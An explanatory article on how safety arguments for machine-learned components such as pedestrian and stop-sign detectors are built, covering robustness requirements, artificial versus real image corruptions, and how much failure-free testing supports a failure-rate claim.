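# Evidence that a safety-relevant AI component is robust: test results, field results and independent assessment

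## What a safety argument is and where test evidence fits

A pedestrian detector is a program that marks people in images from a car's camera. In some automatic emergency braking systems, a radar picks up an object on a collision course, the detector classifies the object as a person or not, and a controller applies the brakes if it is a person. Present-day detectors are neural networks, which learn from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. If the detector misses a person, the car keeps moving towards them, and if it reports a person where there is none, the car can brake hard with a lorry close behind. Engineers call such a part a safety-relevant component because its failure can cause harm or remove a protection against harm.

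Hospital alarms that predict which patients will get worse are also safety-relevant components, as are the filters that keep a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from helping someone build a weapon. In each case, somebody has to decide whether to rely on the component. The developer usually has good test results, but it is less clear what they justify. A detector that found 96% of the pedestrians in a test may still fail on children, in fog, or on an image made to fool it, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether 96% is high enough.

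### Claims, arguments and evidence

Such a justification usually takes the form of a safety argument, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as petrochemicals and transport, where assurance once meant following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the reader presumes the system unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise, and a checklist of good practices doesn't count as an argument. Some critics think safety cases breed false confidence. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though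 most practitioners believe it does.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians within 50 metres". Evidence is an artefact that establishes a fact, such as a test report, a log or a proof. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a rule that links what the developer knows or assumes to the claim. The argument is easy to leave out, but even an accurate test report can fail to support the claim if no one has explained why the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive.

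No single test can establish that a car is safe for pedestrians, so the developer breaks that claim into smaller ones, starting from a hazard. In an example from *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a car approaches a row of parked vehicles just as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous event is a collision, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, engineers refine such goals into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally hardware and software requirements. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) derives the requirements for a learned component from the ways it could contribute to each hazard.

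SMIRK, a Swedish emergency-braking demonstrator that runs only in a simulator, is a public example of a safety argument that runs from a top requirement down to test results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives the complete safety case for its detector. The top requirement is that the system starts emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians, and the "only if" covers ghost braking, the team's name for braking when no person is there. The team then set numeric limits for the detector and tested it on simulated figures kept out of the training images.

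| Claim | Evidence from the simulator |
|---|---|
| The system brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | It braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and in none of the 13 with a plain geometric shape |
| The detector finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres | 94.4% |
| It misses at most 7% within 50 metres | 3.2% |
| It makes at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres | About one per 6,900 |

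Every row passes, but the car hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one of them, the person started 20 metres away and ran towards a car moving at 16 metres per second. The detector reacted at the first possible moment and the brakes came on, but the car hit the person at 15.99 metres per second. The system met the requirement, which was to start braking. Detection results can't settle whether starting to brake protects the person, because that depends on speeds and stopping distances.

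Each step down also depends on assumptions about the world. Requirements engineers write the relation as D, S ⊨ R: given the domain assumptions D, a system that meets specification S will satisfy requirement R. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) applied this relation to a detector and a braking controller in a driving simulator, varying the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with small children, people crossing from left to right, or bad weather. They count a failure as a breach of the requirement only if it happened within the operating domain, which is the set of conditions that D allows and in which the system is meant to work. They treat extreme fog as a sign that the domain was defined too broadly. Narrowing the domain to exclude extreme fog is justified only if something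 then prevents the car from relying on the detector in those conditions. Otherwise, pedestrians face the same risk as before, even though the argument has been repaired.

### What "robust" can mean

"Robust" is the word most likely to cause trouble in a safety argument. Lee and colleagues note that different teams may mean substantially different things by a robustness claim. Robustness generally means keeping the required performance when inputs vary, but inputs vary in quite different ways.

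Some of the variation is natural. People on a country road may be tall or short, walk or run, and face the car or turn away, and the lens is sometimes dirty. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) separates a performance requirement, which sets what the detector must achieve, from a robustness requirement, which sets the range of conditions over which it must keep achieving it. The evidence for meeting the robustness requirement is a test sample spread over that range, with a result for each part, because a good average can hide poor results in some conditions. SMIRK's detector found 98% of the pedestrians in its final test images but only 84% of those partly hidden from view, and the second figure fell to 78% once another network began screening out unfamiliar images.

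Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can happen well inside the operating domain, so *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats "in the domain" and "in the distribution" as separate conditions, and an input must meet both. For example, SMIRK's image set contains only eight human figures. A hiker with a large rucksack on a real country road could satisfy every condition of weather, speed and road type in SMIRK's domain but resemble none of those figures, and adding more images of the same eight would not help.

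Attackers can also cause a classifier to make errors. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes adversarial examples, images with changes that a person wouldn't notice but that make a classifier switch its answer, often drastically. Some adversarial examples work in the physical world, such as small stickers on a traffic sign.

Evidence about one kind of robustness doesn't transfer to the others. A test on randomly drawn images estimates how often the detector fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. It doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker, who may need only one bad image in a million, or on a population the test never sampled. Similarly, a proof that tiny pixel changes can't alter the output doesn't show that the detector works in fog, which changes all the pixels a lot. Bloomfield and Rushby write that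 the techniques that guarantee this sort of stability have scaled only to relatively simple systems. They also object that the aim is accurate perception, not stability. A detector can be perfectly stable without being accurate, for example if it never reports a pedestrian.

SMIRK's safety case mostly covers natural variation, and only in clear daylight. Borg and colleagues left out attacks because the automotive standard they followed excludes them. That choice is legitimate as long as anyone who later cites the result as showing that the detector is "robust" also says what it is robust to.

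### Fixture evidence and field evidence

All of SMIRK's test results are fixture evidence, meaning results from a prepared arrangement in which the tester sets the inputs and the pass criteria. The word comes from mechanical testing, where a fixture is the clamp or rig that holds a part while a machine loads it. Programmers borrowed it for the known starting data on which a software test runs. Safety standards mostly use the terms verification, validation and operational data instead. Dummies on a test track, simulators and scripted sets of prompts for a language model are all fixtures. A collection of photographs from real streets is also a fixture once someone has fixed its contents and labelled them, because the tester chose the images.

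Field evidence comes from operating the component in its intended setting. Lee and colleagues treat operational and field data as a separate category of evidence in AI safety cases.

With a fixture, the tester knows the right answer, can repeat the test after every change, and can stage a near-collision without endangering anyone. But a fixture tests only situations that someone thought to include. Borg and colleagues report that their simulated scenes barely varied apart from moving clouds, and that objects appeared only when a script put them there. They also gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature, and acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results of the braking tests.

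Field use produces situations that nobody thought to test. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise, which then dragged them for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included this, and clearly expect the answer to be no. But field evidence builds up slowly, and it often doesn't show whether the component was right. If the detector misses someone and the driver brakes in time, there may be no record of the miss.

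### Why the usual software evidence runs out

For conventional safety-critical software, such as that in aircraft, engineers examine how the program works as well as testing it, because the required failure rates are too low for any feasible amount of testing to confirm. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this examination into showing that the specification meets the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that any part of the implementation that serves no requirement does no harm. In practice, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, measure coverage (the share of the code that the tests have run), and have colleagues review the source code.

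These methods work very poorly on a pedestrian detector. The requirement to recognise children can't be traced to particular lines of code, because the behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that training adjusted together. Coverage is nearly meaningless, because the program runs much the same arithmetic on every image, and one photograph of an empty road exercises almost all of it. A reviewer can confirm that the code is correct, but the code would be the same if the training had gone badly. A check for content that serves no identifiable requirement would flag more or less all the weights.

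Even a reviewer who understood every weight in a model would have no complete specification to compare them with. Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for situations where the normal conditions for completely specifying what a system should do are missing. Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every pose, costume and light, which is one reason developers use machine learning. They collect examples instead, and the examples become the working specification. The gap is wider with large language models because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover many of the capabilities only after training.

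In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) propose narrowing such gaps with causal models, which state explicitly what causes what in the system and its environment. These models would let developers argue more rigorously that their safety requirements are complete and consistent. Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain regardless, because the system and its environment are so complex.

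Parts of the conventional approach still apply, but to the data rather than the code. Borg and colleagues formally inspected the requirements and the data specification. They also traced requirements to properties of the image set, for instance that it shows crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. This is useful because it establishes that the developers checked the conditions they had thought of, but the safety argument still depends far more on test results than it would for an ordinary program.

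### When something else can catch the failure

How much a safety argument must rely on tests of a component also depends on whether something else can step in when that component fails. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the learned part as little as possible and adding a guard, a separate component that checks the learned part's behaviour during operation and steps in when a check fails. Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft under AI control that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the aircraft is leaving the block, and a conventional guidance system can take over. Neither contains any machine learning, so engineers can assure both in the traditional way, and the safety claim depends on them. The developer has to show much less about the AI pilot, mainly that it doesn't trigger the guard so often that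 the aircraft becomes useless.

A pedestrian detector is harder to guard, because whatever checks for a person ahead has to perceive the person. If the guard relies on the same perception system as the detector, it will miss any pedestrian that system misses. Detection alone may not be enough. When an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018, its sensors had registered her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, "other" or a bicycle and never established her path, so a guard that relied on the same software would have had no path to check.

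Giving the guard separate sensors and a separately trained network should help. If each system fails on one demand in 10,000 (a demand is one occasion on which the component has to act correctly), both will fail together on one in 100 million only if their failures are independent. Some scenes are hard for both networks, so joint failures can be more common than that. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers can reach modest confidence in independence but see no feasible way to validate it as strongly as this calculation requires.

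A guard can also introduce errors. SMIRK's second network, a learned guard that screens out unfamiliar images, cut false detections from 178 to 21 on the final test images within 50 metres. But it rejected some real pedestrians, raising the share missed from 0.18% to 3.2%. It couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at very close range, so the team does not use it on anything nearer than 10 metres.

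SMIRK's other guard is the driver, who covers only one of the detector's two errors. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and ghost braking, where the car brakes for a person who isn't there, as hardly controllable. The developers can therefore rely on weaker evidence about misses than about false detections, provided they also show that drivers do brake. In a car without a driver, they would need the stronger evidence for both errors.

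## Turning "robust" into a requirement that a test can fail

"The detector is robust" is not a useful requirement for a driverless car, because no test result could contradict it. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, replaces "robust" with numbers. The British Standards Institution published this worked example to show how developers could apply ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. In the example, a neural network draws a box around each traffic sign in frames from a video camera and labels the sign. Other software tracks the signs and decides whether to stop.

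The stop-sign example follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Developers define the component's role, write requirements for it, collect data, train the model, verify it on data kept out of its development, and install it in the real system. At each stage they fill in a template argument that explains why the evidence is good enough, and if a stage goes badly they return to an earlier one. The example is a teaching exercise, so its numbers are not evidence about any real car, but a real developer would face the same gaps between stages.

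### From missed signs to missed frames

In the example, safety engineers start from the harm that missed stop signs could cause and decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are tolerable. Hawkins gives no figure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a journal article built around the same example, suggests deriving one from the performance of a careful and competent human driver. Engineers then divide that figure by the number of stop signs the car will meet over the same distance to get the allowed miss rate. If the car meets 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss one, it has to catch 99.5% of them.

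The detector, however, reports on individual frames, and a car captures dozens of them as it approaches a sign. To convert a requirement about signs into one about frames, the engineers need to know the frame rate, how many detections the decision software waits for, and how far the car travels while braking on a bad road. Hawkins requires the detector to identify stop signs correctly in 95% of frames where one stands within 80 metres on the car's planned path. Neither publication shows the calculation behind the 95%, which matters because detectors with the same frame score can miss very different numbers of signs.

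Suppose the car fails to stop only if the detector misses the sign in ten particular frames in a row, and that it misses 5% of frames. If each miss is independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If whatever hides the sign in one frame hides it in all ten, the chance is 5%. Both detectors score 95%, but on a route with 200 stop signs, the first would almost certainly catch them all and the second would miss about ten.

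Real detectors fall in between, depending on the cause of the error. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in automated driving, treats position errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame. Errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car persist, because the surface is still there in the next frame. Errors caused by ivy covering half of a stop sign would presumably persist for the same reason.

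Engineers therefore need to limit the number of consecutive misses. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the share of simulations without a collision rose with the detection rate only up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracking software deletes its record of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

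Borg and colleagues set such a limit for SMIRK, their simulated emergency-braking system. In at least 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, the detector must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame. A detector that missed pedestrians in 5% of frames, independently, would fail because about 2.3% of its sequences would contain two or more misses, and the limit allows only 1%.

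Testers also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a miss. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) points out that they may choose to disregard a single missed frame if they can show that it doesn't affect the driving. They must also decide whether to accept a correct but late detection. If they time each detection from the moment the driving software receives it, slow processing appears in the results as missed frames.

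### One score for three hazards

A detector can also make the car brake for a stop sign that isn't there, or put a real sign in the wrong place. It might, for instance, apply a sign on a motorway exit to the main carriageway. The example requirement has a separate limit for each hazard.

| Hazard | Limit on the detector | Related measure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stop sign | Correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Recall |
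| False stop sign | Probability below 1% per frame | Precision |
| Misplaced stop sign | Within 1.2 metres of the true position | Intersection over union |

The wording also needs care, because a reader could take Hawkins's version of the second limit to allow false signs in up to 99% of frames. The table uses the clear version from Paterson and colleagues.

Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported signs that are real. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Testers usually count a detection as correct if this score passes a cut-off, often 0.5.

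The detector also attaches a confidence to each detection. If developers lower the confidence required to report a sign, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision is the mean of that area across object classes. Hawkins turns all three limits into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

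A detector can meet that requirement and still exceed the limit on misses. Suppose it never reports a false sign and finds 92% of the real ones. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92, so the area under the curve is 0.92 and the detector passes. But it misses 8% of signs, and the limit is 5%.

The score is an even worse guide to how often a detector reports false signs, because precision depends on how common real signs are in the test. A detector might find 95% of stop signs and report a false one in 1% of the frames without any. If half of 10,000 test frames show a stop sign, it makes 4,750 correct reports and 50 false ones, a precision of 99%. If only one frame in 100 shows a stop sign, which is still more than on most roads, the same detector makes 95 correct reports and 99 false ones, and its precision drops to 49%.

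Position is the hardest to translate, because the score measures overlap in the image and the limit is in metres on the road. Hawkins proposes calculating distances from the video to show that an overlap poor enough to fail the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. That would show that the score isn't too strict, but the safety argument needs the reverse, that every breach of the limit also fails the score.

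Such breaches could easily go unnoticed. With a typical camera that has a focal length of, say, 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide spans about nine pixels at 80 metres. A box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall has an overlap of about 0.8 with the correct box, which most testers would accept. If the car estimated distance from the size of the box alone, it would place the sign nearly eight metres too close.

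In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on a single measure is likely to produce systems that meet the acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. SMIRK's developers kept separate limits for misses, false detections and position, which is safer. A composite score is still useful for comparing candidate models during development, although even there Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting misses against false detections.

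Separate limits don't fully solve the problem, because errors of the same kind can do different amounts of harm. Hawkins and colleagues note that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) adds that missing a speed-limit sign matters less on an empty road than on a busy one, and that high recall doesn't by itself make a detector safe.

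### Stating the conditions

The example's robustness requirement is that the detector keeps its score of 0.90 across stated ranges of six conditions. Rain and fog each range from none to high, and glare is either absent or comes from one of three angles. Ambient light is normal, bright or dark. Up to 50% of the sign may be hidden, and its damage ranges from none to severe. The detector should have to reach 0.90 under each condition separately, not just on average.

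"High" fog still needs a definition. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) specifies fog for an automated parking system by visibility, in five bands from 1,610 metres or more down to less than 60. It specifies rain in centimetres per hour and light in lux. If the fog range in the stop-sign example includes the thickest band, no camera-based detector could find 95% of the signs within 80 metres, because a camera can't see that far in that fog. The developers would have to exclude fog this thick from the operating domain or make the car slow down enough to stop within a shorter distance.

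The six ranges allow 1,728 combinations of conditions, or about 74,000 across the 43 classes of sign in the example's data. That dataset has only about 52,000 images. Hawkins requires samples of only the "viable" combinations, but the developers would have to justify leaving out the others.

### German images and a British road

The example uses images from German roads for a car intended for Britain. Under the data requirements, the images must be representative of the car's own camera, cover the weather and lighting conditions, and show only signs found on UK roads, with equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations. The box around each sign must enclose all of it. Hawkins then explains, more convincingly for some requirements than for others, how the developers meet each one.

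To meet the requirement for UK signs, the developers remove signs that aren't used on British roads from the data, but this doesn't add the signs that exist only in Britain. They also can't get equal numbers of each sign, because the UK regulations define far more than 43. They balance the classes by merging several rare wildlife warnings into one, but then they can't use the merged data to test whether the detector tells those warnings apart.

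The German images are reasonable evidence about the stop sign itself, which is a red octagon with the word STOP in both Germany and Britain. They are weaker evidence about its surroundings. British drivers keep to the left, so the sign usually stands on the other side of the picture. The rate of false detections depends on what else along the road looks like a stop sign, and the German images don't show British roadside objects such as advertising boards.

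Hawkins argues that the different camera is acceptable because it has comparable performance and identical resolution. The requirement also covers the camera's position on the vehicle, which is missing from the explanation. Lenses and exposure settings can differ too. A few thousand frames from the target camera on British roads would test the argument directly. If the detector did clearly worse on them, the German results would no longer support the claim.

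People who took no part in development build the verification set. The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues explains that developers shouldn't see it because they could always train a model to get a known image right without fixing the general weakness. The verification team adds extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

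Even when a separate team builds the test set, its data may not be independent of the training data. Where the team can't find real photographs of a hard case, it alters existing images. If the altered images and the training images show the same roads and use the same fog formula, they share the same flaws. The test set also deliberately includes hard cases, so the detector's error rate on it doesn't estimate how often the detector will fail on the road.

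### What a haze score says about fog

Fog is the condition that worries the example's developers most. They want to show that the detector is at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. To do this they use a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, which blends every pixel with a single haze colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

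At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a solid block of colour. The tool varies ε to find the level at which the model starts to fail. It can also search for a mathematical proof that no lower level causes an error, but only for some kinds of network. Hawkins reports that the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to ε = 0.5.

In real fog, contrast fades with distance, so one value of ε can correspond to many different fogs. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If contrast fades exponentially, half of it remains at distance d when the visibility is about 4.3 × d. For a sign 80 metres away, ε = 0.5 therefore corresponds to a visibility of roughly 350 metres, which is in the middle of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's five bands. For a sign 20 metres away, it corresponds to roughly 90 metres. A pass at ε = 0.5 therefore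 can't be converted into a visibility in metres without the distance to the sign.

The blend is also easier to undo than fog. Because it changes every pixel by the same formula, software that stretches the contrast can nearly restore the original image. The example's detector has a preparation step that may normalise light levels. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and can leave droplets on the lens. The DeepCert paper says that ε is a proxy for density and that realistic haze needs more complex models.

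Their own experiments tested an easier task than finding a sign in a street. The model only had to identify the speed limit in a 32 by 32 pixel image already cropped to the sign. The most accurate model on clear images was no longer the best above a haze level of about 0.7, so a developer who chose on clear-weather accuracy could pick the wrong model for fog. One class of sign seemed almost immune to haze, but only because both of the best models gave that label to a solid block of colour.

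In their journal article, Paterson and colleagues describe the plot behind the 0.5 as illustrative. They also say that the plot supports the robustness claim only if 0.5 exceeds the haze expected in normal operation. Nobody can check that without converting haze into visibility. The comparison with human drivers is missing too. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe one approach, which requires the detector to recognise an object after any change to the image that would not stop a human driver from recognising it. To set such a limit, the developers would have to show foggy images to people.

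### Do artificial corruptions predict real ones?

Developers will use altered images because making them is much easier than waiting for bad weather, so it matters how well results on those images predict results in real conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for many models that label every pixel in a street scene, all trained on the same collection of ordinary street images. The team scored the models on images from that collection with 15 kinds of artificial damage, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

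Models that did well on the artificial damage mostly did well on the real photographs. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.759, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly. But the correlation varied a lot between conditions.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
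| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The usefulness of a test image therefore can't be judged just from how much it looks like the real condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a second benchmark, also concludes that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions. But it compares the same kinds of corruption with the same real photographs as the first, so it adds less evidence than an independent replication would.

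Agnihotri and colleagues limit their conclusion to relative comparisons. This limit is crucial for a safety argument because a correlation can show that the better model on artificial images tends to be the better one on real images without showing how good either model is. If every model lost ten points in artificial snow and thirty in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but a detector that passed the artificial test could still fail on the road.

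The stop-sign requirement is a fixed threshold, so artificial images can help the developers choose between candidates but can't show that the chosen one scores 0.90 in real weather. For fog, artificial images may not be reliable even for choosing, because at a correlation of 0.349 the artificial scores account for only about 12% of the variation between models. The developers would need at least enough real foggy photographs to check whether the artificial ones give similar scores.

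### What AMLAS leaves to the developer

The stop-sign example follows AMLAS but still ends up with a composite score and a haze level without units. AMLAS lists what developers have to justify but gives them little help in judging whether a justification succeeds. Shahbeigi and Hawkins acknowledge that AMLAS lacks detailed methods for writing and assessing requirements, and Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions.

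Most of the method's applications so far involve models that learn from labelled examples. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* that existing approaches to safety cases don't cover cars that take spoken or written instructions, since a passenger could tell the car to do something dangerous.

The British Standards Institution's example stops at verification, and Paterson and colleagues extend it to installation. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the model that stores its weights less precisely. This can lower performance, so the developers have to repeat the tests on the car's hardware.

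Experience in hospitals suggests that the early stages are the hardest. When a team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis, clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as an unsafe treatment. In a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, one hazard was discovered only during deployment. The system could correctly report cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue, a result that would have met a requirement covering only the accuracy of the diagnosis.

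## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

A developer can check fairly quickly whether a detector finds 95% of stop signs, because a detector that falls well short will soon miss some. Rare failures are much harder to test for. Suppose an emergency-braking system is allowed to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it needs to brake for a person. Passing 100 tests in a row is very weak evidence that the system meets this limit, because one that fails ten times as often as allowed would also pass all 100 about nine times out of ten.

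### The bound for a run without failures

If a system fails on each demand with probability p, and one failure doesn't make another more or less likely, its chance of getting through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a run so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

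The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a limit of one failure in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 clean demands, or about 30,000. Conversely, n clean demands support the claim that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Doctors use the rule too, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical papers that recommend reporting an upper bound for complications that haven't happened yet. If none of 30 patients has had a complication, the true rate could still be about 10%.

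In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain that the "95% confidence" attached to such a result means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a run without failures would happen at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the system is good enough. That probability also depends on how plausible it was, before the test, that the system was good enough.

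Good systems can fail the test too. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands, a tenth of the rate the limit allows, has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000. A tester who wants to allow one failure needs about 47,000 demands to support the same claim, and has to choose that plan in advance. Extending a planned 30,000-demand run to 47,000 after seeing one failure gives the system a second chance to pass. For a system exactly at the limit, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

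### When the bound holds

The formula counts independent demands, which are easy to overcount because misses in successive frames tend to occur together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 25 frames per pedestrian and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 30,000 frames without a miss are equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones and support a failure-rate limit of roughly 1 in 2,900. If the frames of each pedestrian always succeed or fail together, there are only 1,200 independent demands, which support a limit of 1 in 400.

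The tests also have to resemble real use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night. In a test with 2% night scenes, it misses about one in 34,000 and has a fair chance of finishing without a miss. In a car that meets 30% of its pedestrians at night, it misses about one in 3,300. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing learned components, replaces the single failure rate with a separate one for each situation. Developers can then weight each rate by how often the situation occurs in use.

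Finally, the software has to stay the same. Repairing a failure found in testing may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The count of failure-free demands therefore starts again after a repair, unless the developer can justify carrying results over from the earlier version.

### The limits for aircraft software

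In the early 1990s, when airliners were coming to depend on software, computer scientists worked out what this means for very strict requirements. The usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

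Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running ten copies around the clock would wait, on average, about 114,000 years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

Finding and repairing faults one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In a military control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, increasing the average time between failures from about 290 to 1,050 units of running time required total testing time to rise from about 6,400 to 74,000. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from another program and estimated that it would need about 17 repairs to reach one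 failure per billion hours, and that finding the last fault alone would take 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than real operation.

Littlewood and Strigini also show that a failure-free run is only limited evidence of how a program will perform later. If an observer with no initial opinion about the failure rate sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, the observer should expect an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours. By the same formula, the observer can be 95% sure only that the program will run for another 53 hours without failing. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of another billion.

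Littlewood and Strigini look back at this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and reject the claim, often made by later writers, that it proved a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do, and fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts start to matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks the answers marks them correctly.

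### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, applied the failure-free formula to driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers covered 100 million miles for every 1.09 deaths. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would need to test them for 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

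This is the best case, because real cars will sometimes kill people. If their death rate were close to human drivers', measuring it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without either would be enough to compare those rates with human drivers'. But a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still fail to detect a pedestrian at high speed.

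Bigger fleets make the driving feasible. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) estimates that 10,000 cars would cover the distance in six weeks. But a company that tests safety by putting 10,000 cars on public roads exposes the public to the risk before it knows whether the cars are safe. Such evidence is therefore much more useful for deciding whether to keep cars on the road than whether to release them.

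Miles are also a poor measure of a component's reliability. Empty motorways have almost no pedestrians to detect, so 275 million miles of driving could test a pedestrian detector very few times. The result would support a claim about the whole car on that mix of roads, but it would be weak evidence of how often the detector misses people.

### What earlier evidence can save

The calculation behind the 275 million miles leaves out anything the developer knew before the road test. A Bayesian assessor can include that knowledge in a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's exact shape.

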